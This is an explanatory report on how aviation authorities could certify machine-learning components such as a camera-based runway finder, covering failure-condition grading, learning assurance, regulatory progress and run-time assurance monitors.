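# Evidence for certifying AI in aircraft: recognising uncertainty, failing safely, human override and reconstructing decisions

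## How aircraft systems are approved and where machine learning does not fit

Before airlines may fly a new type of aeroplane, an aviation authority must find that the design meets its airworthiness rules. In this process, called certification, the manufacturer produces the evidence and the authority decides whether it is good enough. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Both built their rules for onboard systems around equipment whose designers can state in advance what it will do and explain afterwards, part by part, why it did it.

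In machine learning, engineers give a program many examples instead of writing rules, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its outputs match the examples. Manufacturers want it in aircraft mainly for tasks that nobody has managed to write rules for, such as interpreting camera images.

A camera-based runway finder, for example, films the view ahead during the approach, and a neural network picks out the runway in each frame. Ordinary software then uses the runway's apparent shape and position to work out how far the aeroplane is from the correct approach path, and sends steering guidance to the pilots' displays or the autopilot. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, the weights, come from training on labelled pictures of runways. Much of the system's appeal is that it needs no radio transmitter on the ground. EASA used a visual landing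 guidance system from the company Daedalean as a test case for its guidance on machine learning, the Concept Paper whose second issue appeared in March 2024.

### What could go wrong, and how often

Early in a certification project, engineers work out what would happen if each of the aeroplane's functions stopped working or worked wrongly. They call each such outcome a failure condition and grade it by its effect on the aeroplane and the people in it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular, describes one acceptable way to meet the system-safety rule for large aeroplanes, though applicants may propose others. It has five grades and ties each to a probability. The grade also determines how rigorously engineers must develop the function, on a scale of five development assurance levels from A, the most rigorous, down to E.

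| Failure condition | Typical effect | Acceptable average probability per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a crew too burdened to perform reliably; serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or extra workload; possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
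| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000, with no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

The circular is only guidance, while regulation 25.1309 is binding. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) amended that regulation in August 2024. EASA had already put a harmonised version of the criteria into its specifications for large aeroplanes in October 2003, according to a standards database at NIST, the US standards institute.

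The FAA defines average probability per flight hour as the number of times a condition is expected to occur over the working lives of all aeroplanes of a type, divided by the total hours they fly. At one in a billion, the condition is never expected to occur in the whole fleet. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the one-in-a-billion figure from a limit of fewer than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all systems together. It assumes that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident and divides the limit equally among them, which gives each condition 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour. The target is less precise than it looks because the 100 is an assumption.

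Meeting the numerical probability limits is not enough for approval. The FAA first set these limits in 1982, when systems had become too interconnected to assess simply one fault at a time, and meant them to supplement engineering judgement. An older rule also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable it is. A "single" failure includes any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent, so if one overheating bay would disable two computers, their loss counts as a single failure. This definition creates a problem for neural networks, discussed later.

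### How conventional software earns approval

Failure rates suit parts that wear out, which software does not. A software mistake is present from the first flight and takes effect every time the triggering situation occurs, so the FAA treats it as an error that may cause a failure, not as a failure in itself. Testers can find such errors directly in a simple device by trying everything. The FAA concedes that exhaustive testing of a complex device may be impossible because nobody can determine all its possible states, or impractical because there are too many tests to run.

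Development assurance is all the planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. It takes the place of calculating the probability that software contains a mistake, which nobody does for level A software. The level indicates how rigorously people looked for mistakes.

The accepted method for approving software is a standard called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. Suppose, for example, that an autopilot must disconnect if the aeroplane's two altitude sensors disagree. Engineers start with that system requirement and refine it by specifying how many feet the sensors must differ by, for how long, and what warning the crew receives. The requirement is then specific enough for a programmer to write as a condition and an action in a few lines of code.

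Reviewers then check traceability by following links from each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and from each line back to the requirement that justifies it. This check finds code that no requirement calls for and requirements that were never implemented. Testers write their tests from the requirements and measure structural coverage, the share of the code that those tests exercise. If no test made the sensors disagree, the disconnect branch would show up as unexecuted, and someone would have to find out whether a test was missing, a requirement was missing, or the code should not be there.

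These checks depend on one another. Coverage is informative because the code has distinct parts, and those parts are meaningful because each traces to a requirement that one person wrote and another can read.

### Where a trained network breaks the chain

Two standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, set up a joint committee to examine how far this holds for machine learning. Its first product, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (2021), reviews whether the existing system, software and hardware standards are compatible with the way engineers develop learned software. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, summarise the concerns in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* and report the committee's conclusion that the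 traditional methods are not sufficient on their own.

Machine learning first causes difficulty when engineers write requirements. They can write one for the runway finder as a whole, such as a maximum error in the position it reports, but they cannot write the next level down, a description in terms of pixels of what makes something a runway. If they could, they would not need a network. The training images take the place of that missing description, which is why the committee's concerns include whether the training data is sufficient. A gap in the images works like a gap in the requirements but is much harder to notice. For example, if the images include no runway half covered in snow, nobody has decided what the network should do with one.

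Machine learning also breaks traceability. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that when the implementation is learned, "those links are broken". A network may have thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic, and none of them corresponds to "runway edge" or "too dark to judge" in a way that a reviewer could check. The reviewer can still confirm that the onboard code faithfully reproduces the trained network, but can no longer trace the network to its purpose.

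Structural coverage can still be measured for a neural network, but it means little. Coverage is informative when code has branches, and a network has almost none because every input passes through the same arithmetic. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can therefore yield 100% coverage. For example, one image of a dry runway at noon would give full coverage without testing how the network performs at dusk.

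Machine learning also weakens other safety engineering practices. In a failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list how each component of a system could fail and what would follow. The FAA warns that a learned component's anomalous behaviour may not be identified, "or even identifiable". Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the model in the aircraft can differ subtly from the one the engineers evaluated, because engineers train networks on powerful computers and then run them on small avionics processors.

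The processor that runs a trained network, and the code that does its arithmetic, can still go through much of the conventional process. The network's outputs are not random, and similar inputs give consistent results. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for networks that stay fixed after training, because those regulations require only that a system do its intended job and that its failures have acceptable effects. But there is no agreed means of compliance, which is an accepted method for showing that a requirement is met.

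A neural network's mistakes are also hard to classify within the approval process as a whole. The process uses probabilities to deal with random failures and rigorous development to deal with design errors, and a network's mistakes don't fit neatly into either category. When the runway finder mistakes a taxiway for the runway, no component has worn out, so there is no failure rate to look up, and there is no wrong line of code to correct. A network that is right on 99.9% of images is still working as it was trained to when it gets the other 0.1% wrong.

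### How authorities narrow the problem

Neither authority has waited for a general solution. Both have begun by limiting what they will consider.

The FAA distinguishes mainly between learned AI, which is static in operation, and learning AI, which keeps adapting in service. With learned AI, training ends before the aircraft flies, and the designer submits one fixed version for approval. The manufacturer may use flight data to train a better version, but that version has to go through assurance before it flies. With learning AI, nobody can assess each version, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process. The FAA regards that as a research topic and suggests it may need new regulations, perhaps with recurrent certification. Any runway finder that an authority could approve today would be learned AI, with its weights frozen.

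EASA sorts applications by who decides and who acts. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, gives four levels:

- Level 0 is automated gathering and analysis of information, with no direct contact with a user and no link to a decision.
- Level 1 assists a person, who still decides and acts. A runway finder that draws its guidance on a display for a pilot to follow by hand would belong here.
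- Level 2 takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight, as the same finder would if it steered through the autopilot while the pilot watched.
- Level 3 operates with limited or no human intervention in real time.

Until this year the guidance covered only Levels 1 and 2. In June EASA (2026) released a third issue for comment, which extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations where the responsible person is elsewhere or not present at all.

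These levels are easy to confuse with the development assurance levels. They describe how authority is divided between person and machine, whereas development assurance levels reflect the harm that a failure could do. A Level 1 display that misleads a pilot in poor visibility may cause a crash, just as a faulty Level 2 autopilot may.

EASA and the FAA also describe the division differently. EASA's second issue called Level 2 "human-AI teaming". The FAA rejects such language on safety grounds. It holds that an AI cannot be a copilot, because a copilot can be responsible for something, while the people who designed a system are responsible for its behaviour. Pilots who think of the system as a colleague may also wrongly expect it to malfunction the way a person does.

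Authorities handle whatever falls inside these limits with procedures that long predate AI. When a design has a feature that the existing rules do not cover, the authority can write a special condition, an extra requirement for that project alone. EASA and the applicant settle questions of interpretation and method in a Certification Review Item; the FAA's equivalent is the issue paper. These instruments let an authority approve one product without committing to a rule for all products. For now, authorities rely mostly on these instruments for AI, because the general European rules are still only a proposal from November 2025.

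Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one successful case. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends an efficient cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The company sent the FAA a white paper describing the network's design, its operational design domain (the conditions in which it should work), its training data and procedure, and its test results against the requirements. The company and the FAA agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper. The network was not held to lighter requirements for being only a small part of a larger software product.

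That is a precedent, but an easy case. The function is level D and only gives advice, which the pilot can ignore. It also replaces an algorithm, so the engineers could in principle compute the right answer for any input and compare. A runway finder has no such reference in flight, and it is at the other end of the table. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will not initially accept applications with a learned component at level A or B. The first joint SAE and EUROCAE standard, which they expected in mid-2026, covers only levels C and D, and the committee had not reached agreement on the two upper levels. Whether the runway finder falls within these limits depends on what happens when it fails.

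### Guidance that vanishes and guidance that is wrong

The runway finder can fail in two ways. In the first, the steering cues disappear and an alert comes on. The pilots fly a go-around, or continue with another landing aid or by eye. They have more work and less margin, so the condition is probably minor or major, depending on the weather and how low the aeroplane is. In the second, the finder locks on to the wrong strip of tarmac, or places the runway's near end a few hundred metres short of where it is, but the cues stay steady and look normal. The pilots or autopilot follow them towards the wrong place. On an approach in poor visibility, that is at least hazardous and quite possibly catastrophic.

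A catastrophic failure condition must be 10,000 times rarer than a major one. Anything that reliably turns wrong guidance into absent guidance is therefore very valuable, even if it does not make the network more accurate. This is why a system's ability to recognise its own uncertainty matters for safety.

The FAA's circular already contains the reasoning, for failures of any kind. If the effects of a failure *and* of not announcing it are catastrophic, then the combination must be extremely improbable. Write *w* for the rate of wrong guidance per flight hour and *m* for the fraction of wrong guidance that goes unannounced. The requirement is then

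*w* × *m* ≤ 10⁻⁹.

Suppose, for illustration, that the finder gives seriously wrong guidance once in 100,000 flight hours. Then *m* can be at most 10⁻⁴, so the warning must miss no more than one error in 10,000. If engineers could cut the share of missed errors to a tenth of that, they could accept a network that is wrong ten times as often.

The arithmetic is sound, but *m* is a slippery quantity. It has to hold in just those conditions where the network goes wrong, and low sun on a wet surface may both mislead the network and leave its stated confidence high. Here the wide meaning of "single failure" comes back. If one cause can produce both the wrong guidance and the silence, and the applicant cannot show that the two are independent, then the logic of the FAA's rule makes them one failure, and one failure may not be catastrophic however rare it is. (One could object that a misread image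 is an error and not a failure in the FAA's sense. That would be a thin defence to bring to a certification meeting.)

A warning can also be a false alarm, which takes away good guidance. The FAA requires applicants to assess nuisance alerts as well as missed ones. If losing the guidance is classed as a major failure condition, equipment failures and false alarms together may cause it no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A finder that gave an uncertainty warning on every tenth approach would rarely mislead anyone, but airlines would not buy it because they would lose its guidance too often.

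Even a perfect warning helps only if it leads to a timely response. Where a safety case relies on the crew, the FAA expects the applicant to verify that the indication appears, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly in time. It does not accept a calculated probability of pilot error as a substitute for this verification, because it considers such calculations infeasible at present. EASA lists alerting, override and recovery as parts of a workable human role, and says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

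Some errors will go undetected. After an accident involving conventional software, an investigator can read the code and work out why a given input produced a given output, but nobody can read a neural network's weights that way. If the aircraft did not record the images, outputs and confidence values, investigators may never learn why the network gave the guidance it did.

An authority deciding whether to approve the runway finder therefore needs evidence that it meets four requirements. The system must recognise when it is uncertain and signal this before its guidance does harm. It must fail safely, leaving the aeroplane able to continue or end the flight without an accident. It must let a person override it early enough for the override to help. It must leave a record from which someone who was not there can reconstruct what it did and why.

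## The case for approving the way a model is built

When an authority certifies ordinary software, most of its evidence comes from the record of how engineers built the system. EASA and the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee think it can largely do the same with a neural network. In their view, if engineers control the data, training and verification, and tie all of this work to a declared operational design domain (ODD), the authority can trust the network for much the same reason it trusts a conventional autopilot.

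Development assurance requires engineers to know where mistakes get into flight software. It has never proved that the software is free of mistakes, and it does not require a person to have written each line. Mistakes get into conventional software through the requirements, the design and the code, but in machine learning most of them get in through the data and the training, so engineers should search there.

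Learning assurance is EASA's term for planned activities that give confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors in data and training. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) describes it as EASA's equivalent of development assurance for traditional software.

The committee is writing the matching industry standard, which has the number ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. In SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting that August, it explained how little of the existing structure it wants to disturb. Engineers would still grade failure conditions and write system requirements as they do now, and would still use the existing standards for ordinary code and electronics. The new objectives cover only the "machine learning constituent", meaning one or more models together with the data processing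 they need in order to run. In the runway finder, that includes the code that crops and shrinks each camera frame. (A network trained on frames shrunk in one way may do badly on frames shrunk in another, so it would be a mistake to assess the network alone.)

### Learning assurance for the runway finder

EASA developed the method on this kind of system. Its Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) studies with Daedalean supplied the visual landing example in EASA's Concept Paper. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with design down the left side and the matching tests up the right. The CoDANN studies turned the V into a W because engineers verify a learned component twice, once after training and again when it runs on the aircraft's computer.

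The work starts with the ODD. The table below shows what part of one might look like for the runway finder. All figures in this example are invented.

| Condition | Declared limits | What engineers must collect as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the runway's near end | 300 m to 3 km | Images from every distance, including the far limit, where the runway is small |
| Position | Up to 5° either side of the centreline; 2° to 4° above the horizontal | Approaches that deliberately stray from the correct path |
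| Light | Daylight, with the sun at least 5° above the horizon | Low sun ahead, behind and to the side |
| Weather | Visibility of at least 5 km | Haze, rain and the shadows of broken cloud |
| Surface | Dry, damp or wet, without snow or ice | The same runways in all three states |
| Runway | Paved and marked, 20 to 60 m wide | Many airports, including some with parallel taxiways |

EASA distinguishes the ODD of the learned component from the operational domain of the system around it. An aeroplane may land on a snowy runway using a radio aid even though its crew is not allowed to use the network there. The limit also means that the finder must not guide an approach to a half-covered runway, and either the crew or the equipment has to notice the snow.

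Engineers next turn the system requirements into requirements on the data. Suppose the camera spreads a 60-degree view across 4,000 pixels. From 3 km away, a runway 45 m wide takes up about 52 of them, and the finder's ordinary software calculates the distance from that width. A two-pixel error in the width makes the distance wrong by about 4%, or 115 m. If the system requirement allows a 5% error, the camera, the network and the labels on the training images can together be wrong by about 2.6 pixels. From 300 m, the runway appears ten times as wide, so the allowance rises to about 26 pixels.

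This lets one engineer write a specific requirement and another check it, which nobody could do with a pixel-by-pixel description of a runway. For example, they could require every label to place the runway's edges to within half a pixel at long range. Labels this accurate are hard to draw by hand, so the engineers may have to compute them from surveyed runway coordinates and the aeroplane's recorded position.

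Then the engineers have to show that the images are complete, which means that they cover the whole ODD. Suppose they divide the conditions into six distance bands, five sideways positions, four heights, six kinds of light, four of weather, three of surface and five of runway. These combine in

6 × 5 × 4 × 6 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 43,200 ways,

and a hundred images of each would come to 4.3 million. If someone then remembers that the window in front of the camera may be clean, wet, dirty or scratched, there are 172,800 combinations. No flight-test budget stretches to that. Engineers can fill the gaps with simulated images, provided they can show that the simulator draws a wet runway realistically. Or they can settle for covering every *pair* of conditions, which takes only a few dozen combinations. Covering pairs should expose a network that fails on wet runways in low sun. It could easily miss one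 that fails only on wet, narrow runways in low sun.

The images must also be representative, so that conditions appear about as often as they do in service. This requirement conflicts with completeness. Suppose the network gives bad guidance on 0.01% of ordinary approaches but on 2% of approaches to a wet runway in low sun, and one approach in 200 meets those conditions. Its average error rate is only about 0.02%, but half of its errors happen on those approaches. A representative test would measure the average correctly but include hardly any of them, so it could miss the weakness. Testing equal numbers of images from each condition would reveal the weakness but give the wrong average. Engineers need both tests, or one of them and a defensible estimate of how often each condition occurs.

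During training, developers record the version of the data, the structure of the network, the settings and the random starting values, so that they can repeat the run and explain why they chose this model over the others. They also have to manage what EASA calls the trade-off between bias and variance. A network with too little capacity misses real patterns, while one with too much can fit coincidences in the training images. For example, if most of the wet runways were at a single airport, the network may learn to treat the colour of the grass there as a sign that a runway is wet.

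Engineers test the model on images they kept out of its training. The difference between its error on these and its error on the training images is the generalisation gap, and a large gap suggests that the model has memorised its examples. The test images have to be independent of the training images. A camera running at 20 frames a second for a one-minute approach produces 1,200 images, all of the same runway in the same light. If engineers split these at random between the two sets, the model will score well because it has trained on nearly identical images. They should divide the images by airport, or at least by flight, and report the amount of testing in approaches rather than images.

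Engineers test robustness by dimming an image, blurring it or adding a dead insect to one corner of the image, then checking that the reported position moves no more than the requirement allows.

The engineers then move the model onto the flight computer. Training usually stores each weight as a 32-bit number, but a small avionics processor may have room for only eight bits per weight, which allow 256 different values. If the rounding shifts a runway edge by half a pixel, that uses about a fifth of the 2.6 pixels of error available. The engineers therefore repeat the tests on the real hardware, compare the results with the original ones, and confirm that the computer processes each frame in time.

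By the end, a reviewer can trace "wet runway" from its line in the ODD to a data requirement, a set of images and test results, and back again. The reviewer can also spot conditions with no images, much like untested requirements, and images that match no declared condition, much like code that no requirement calls for. The best thing about learning assurance is that it provides this substitute for the traceability a learned component lacks.

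### How much evidence is enough

These steps specify what an engineer should show, but not how small the generalisation gap should be or how many wet runways are enough. When EASA published the second issue of the Concept Paper in March 2024, it still lacked much of this detail and expected to get it from industry standards, certification projects and a research project called MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval).

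Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried out MLEAP over two years, with EU research money and under EASA's management. Their task was to identify concrete means of compliance for learning assurance. They worked on generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness, topics that EASA considers central to making AI assurance workable.

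Measurements of these properties have limits that better methods will not remove. Engineers can compare the mix of conditions in their images with the mix in service, but only for conditions that somebody recorded with each image. Results on a test set support predictions about flights similar to those in the set. Robustness tests cover only the disturbances that engineers thought to apply. In each case people decide what to cover before they start measuring, and the authority still has to judge whether they chose well.

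In its September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA recommends that they ask an applicant how it selected its data and whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions. The paper does not specify which answers they should accept.

### From guidance to European law

The Concept Paper is guidance, not law. EASA describes its contents as a first set of usable objectives, neither definitive nor detailed, and warns that the guidance does not guarantee final approval. It becomes binding on an applicant through a special condition.

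EASA wrote the first of these, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), after applicants proposed putting a deep neural network into their systems. It requires the applicant to demonstrate compliance with each applicable objective in the first issue of EASA's Concept Paper, and to plan the system's development accordingly. EASA considered a special condition necessary because its specifications for small aeroplanes did not deal adequately with explainability or ethics. It did not claim that the general safety requirements in those specifications fail to cover neural networks, which puts it close to the FAA's position on networks that stay fixed after training. The condition came with no means of compliance, so a company knew which objectives it had to meet but had to agree with EASA on how to meet them.

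The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, adds a second source of requirements. It applies to aircraft indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation-safety law. The amendment requires aviation rule-makers to take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI when they write rules for AI systems that serve as safety components. These requirements, in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, include risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The maker of a runway finder should therefore meet them as aviation rules, within the existing certification process.

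EASA responded by publishing a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA wants the proposal to support AI in the aviation domains that Article 108 identifies and to provide one framework that other domains can adopt later. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the proposal addresses Level 1 and Level 2 systems. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that learn from data.

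The proposal is deliberately general. A second proposal, which EASA planned for 2026, is to connect it to the rules for particular domains. That will be a large job because EASA's list of affected regulations includes those for pilot licensing, air traffic control, aerodromes and ground handling, as well as all the related certification specifications. When AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* appeared in September, comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

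EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk, as it already does with development assurance levels. The Concept Paper has a chapter on adjusting its objectives in this way, and the 2022 special condition refers applicants to the equivalent chapter in the first issue. That chapter takes account of both the AI level and the criticality of the system. EASA applies the same principle to the tools companies use. For example, an AI tool that labels runway images may need no qualification of its own if engineers independently check every label, but if they rely on the labels unchecked, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

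Meanwhile the guidance has moved ahead of the law. EASA's proposed third issue of the Concept Paper covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI as well as Level 3 systems. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error against a score, usually in a simulator, so a reviewer has no fixed set of labelled images to inspect. Symbolic AI works from explicit rules and stated knowledge. EASA notes that some applicants have returned to it because of aviation's high safety standards. Comments on the third issue, the last Concept Paper EASA planned under its current roadmap, closed on 12 August 2026.

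### The standard that keeps moving

Finishing ED-324/ARP6983 would remove much of the uncertainty about evidence, at least for simpler systems, but work on it has gone on for years. SAE (2024) reported that the committee had mapped EASA's objectives onto its own and was preparing for a ballot, with backing from EASA, the FAA and Brazil's aviation authority.

The ballot closed in April 2025 and brought in about 1,800 comments. Around that time, EUROCAE gave the publication date as 31 December 2025. By August, SAE International and EUROCAE had moved the target to June 2026, with a second SAE ballot planned for March 2026. EUROCAE's current committee page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft and gives a date of 31 December 2026, so an applicant who planned a project around the original date faces a delay of at least a year. Reports on use cases and on reinforcement learning should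 follow by the end of June 2027.

(The title has changed too. It used to promise a "process standard" for development and certification approval, and now offers "considerations" for development and assurance. That may just be tidier drafting, though it does sound like a committee promising less.)

The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on labelled examples, and only models that do not adapt in service. It leaves out information security and human factors, for which the committee is preparing separate reports. SAE International and EUROCAE describe its cap at level C as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology.

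The draft also contains a tension that matters for the runway finder. The committee holds that a deployed model is software, and is therefore either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. In the same presentation, it equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and acceptance of some error. One can reconcile the two by calling a model correct when it meets its threshold, so a finder that is right on 99.9% of images would be correct if that was the agreed figure. But the result then depends heavily on who chose the figure and whether the test images were the right ones.

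### The American approach

The FAA released its roadmap in July 2024, more than four years after EASA's first. The Air Current found no real surprises in its seven guiding principles, its incremental approach or its insistence on treating AI as a tool. Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, points out that the FAA gives no dates, while EASA's roadmap has pilot assistance and human-AI teaming arriving this decade and fully autonomous airliners around 2050.

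According to Urban Air Mobility News, the FAA expected to follow the roadmap with a policy statement towards the end of 2024. In it, the FAA would tell applicants to disclose any use of AI, in their systems or in preparing their documents, and to discuss a certification path early. The FAA also said it would be directly involved in AI projects because of their novelty. Applicants would still have to work out with the FAA what evidence to produce.

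American research on the question has continued with *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from September 2021 to September 2024. It evaluates current verification and validation methods, starting from the premise that it is uncertain how to certify such systems with confidence. Because it is a research report, it does not commit any authority to accepting those methods.

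EASA is building a general framework in public, while the FAA relies more on individual agreements like the one it reached with Collins Aerospace over the cruise-altitude network. Individual agreements are quicker for the first few applicants but less helpful to later applicants, who may not know what the earlier ones agreed.

### The first approvals

Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that EASA might first approve a system that warns of runway overruns, and then one that detects other aircraft.

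Brazil's aviation authority, ANAC, has approved the former. In December 2025 it announced a special condition for AI in aircraft, issued in connection with certifying Embraer's Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System. This system warns pilots in real time if the aeroplane may be unable to stop within the available distance. It is a Level 1 system and cannot intervene in the controls. It uses multi-layer perceptrons, among the oldest and simplest neural networks, with frozen weights. Embraer chose these networks because they calculate quickly and need little memory.

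In July 2026, EASA approved an Embraer overrun-alerting system of the same name for the E2 family of airliners. This may well be the first neural network that EASA has approved for an airliner, but *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (Donald, 2026) mentions only "predictive algorithms", and *EASA Certifies Embraer’s Runway Overrun Alert System for the E2 Jet Family* (de Vries, 2026) does not mention AI. ANAC did not name the aircraft model, so it is a reasonable guess, but not confirmed, that the two systems are the same.

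ANAC's announcement doesn't describe the evidence either. It explains what the networks are for, and that they are frozen and can only warn, but doesn't cover the training data, the ODD or the tests. So the approval proves that it is possible to satisfy an authority, but doesn't much help anyone who wants to know how.

PilotEye, the traffic detector that the avionics company Avidyne developed with Daedalean, would be a more useful precedent for the runway finder. It uses cameras and a neural network to find nearby aircraft and show them to the pilot. Its developers worked to level C, the highest that the draft standard allows. Neither EASA's September 2026 paper nor AVweb's report from EASA's AI conference that month mentions an approval for it.

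This difference between the two projects probably comes from their inputs rather than from scheduling. As de Vries describes it, overrun alerting compares the runway remaining with the distance the aeroplane needs to stop, given its speed, weight and configuration. Each of these is a number with a known range. Engineers can define the ODD in the same quantities, fill it with examples as densely as they like, and compare the output with stopping distances from established physics. They can do none of this when the input is a picture of the sky or a runway.

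### What a good record leaves open

The most serious problem with the process view is that data can be complete with respect to the ODD and still lack images that matter. The ODD for the runway finder has perhaps a dozen conditions, while each camera frame has millions of pixels, so every one of the 43,200 combinations in the example contains an enormous variety of images. A network may treat some of them very differently from others. Engineers might have thousands of pictures of a dry, marked, 45-metre runway at noon but none in which fresh tar lines run across it, or a newly surfaced taxiway beside it is darker and more distinct than the runway.

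Adding "fresh tar lines" to the ODD fixes that case, but the next case will involve a different feature. To be certain of listing every visual feature that could mislead the network, engineers would need to know what the network responds to. They are relying on the process because they don't know that.

Process evidence is also indirect. Suppose a team trains the runway finder twice with the same data, settings and reviews, changing only the random starting values. The two resulting networks may do equally well on the test set and still disagree about an unusual image, because the training data did not determine how to treat it. Their paperwork would be almost identical, so the authority could not use it to judge which network is safer in that situation. Two programmers working from one requirement will also write different code, but a reviewer can read both versions.

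Authorities trust conventional development assurance partly because they have seen how its products behave over decades of flight. There is no comparable history for camera-based networks that went through learning assurance. Networks with good development records may do well in service, but for now that is a prediction.

Proponents have answers to all of these objections, and some are good. Engineers have always overlooked situations when writing specifications for ordinary software, and the industry deals with this by reviewing, testing, investigating what goes wrong and correcting the requirements. Engineers can improve an ODD in the same way. If the finder has trouble with tar lines in trials, they add tar lines to the ODD, collect images and train a new version. EASA wants this work to continue after approval, and suggests that authorities ask how an applicant will detect declining performance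 and changes in the data once the system is in use.

They can also object to the word "indirect". Learning assurance includes testing the finished model twice on data that its developers kept back, and the process gives a reason to believe that those tests were fair. A score of 99.9% on images of unknown origin means little, but it is much stronger evidence if a reviewer can see that the images came from airports that were not in the training data, in conditions chosen in advance.

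EASA also does not rely on learning assurance alone. In the 2022 special condition, it named mitigating residual risk among the challenges it had to address, and its framework includes explainability, human factors and safety risk mitigation as well as the learning process. On this view, the objection about tar lines shows that some doubt always remains, which EASA already accepts.

These replies seem sufficient for a system whose mistakes do little harm. If a traffic detector misses an aircraft that the pilot was supposed to be looking for anyway, or an advisory system suggests a poor cruising altitude, a careful process and steady correction are a sensible way to learn. The replies are much less persuasive where one overlooked kind of image could cause an accident, because the correction would come after the crash. The committee in effect admits this by setting its cap at level C, as does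 EASA by being reluctant, as Bezzecchi and colleagues reported, to accept learned components at levels A and B to begin with.

If the runway finder gives wrong guidance in poor visibility without warning, the failure is at least hazardous. That calls for level B or higher, which the draft standard doesn't cover. The developer could restrict the finder to clear daylight, when the pilot can see the real runway and will notice if the cues point somewhere else. The failure condition might then be no worse than major. An authority could assess that product by this route today, but it would be of no use in the weather where pilots need guidance most. To lift that restriction, the developer needs some other part of the aeroplane to stop the network's mistakes from reaching the pilot or the autopilot.

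## The case for surrounding the AI with simpler software that can take over

Engineers who use run-time assurance assume that the network will sometimes be wrong. They leave it unproven and surround it with simpler software that checks its behaviour and takes over before a mistake can cause an accident. The authority then certifies the surrounding software with the methods it already uses for autopilots.

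Checking an AI's output can be much easier than producing it. Programmers can't write rules for finding a runway in a picture, but they can write one that withdraws the AI's guidance if it would take the aeroplane more than 15 m from the surveyed centreline. A reviewer can trace every line of that code to its requirement. The rule also works despite the fresh tar lines that cause trouble for learning assurance, because it depends only on where the guidance would take the aeroplane.

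### From Simplex to an aviation standard

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and others described in 1998. Simplex pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, highly assured one that can take over, an approach Sha called "using simplicity to control complexity".

NASA later developed a version for small drones with several monitors working at once. According to NASA, the FAA called it "the golden ring for certifying autonomy", and the standards body ASTM International set up a group to turn it into a standard. ASTM published that standard, F3269, in 2017 for unmanned aircraft. The next edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), dropped "unmanned" from its title.

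The table applies the standard's architecture to the runway finder.

| Part | Task | In the runway finder |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the job, without full assurance | The network and the software that turns its output into guidance |
| Input manager | Checks data before the trusted parts use it | Rejects a satellite position that jumps 200 m between readings |
| Safety monitor | Looks for misbehaviour and chooses the response | Compares the reported position with other sensors and a runway map |
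| Switch | Lets exactly one source control the output | Cuts off the network's steering cues |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state | A conventional autopilot flies a go-around |

The monitor can check the network's output, or it can check only the effect on the aircraft. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that, in either case, the trusted parts must have the assurance level that the function itself requires. If wrong guidance would be hazardous, engineers must develop the monitor, switch and recovery function to level B.

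The standard also requires a monitor that can detect the complex function's misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe, wherever the complex function operates. If the runway finder's monitor relies on satellite navigation and someone is jamming the signal, the aeroplane must not use the network there, even if the network would have worked correctly.

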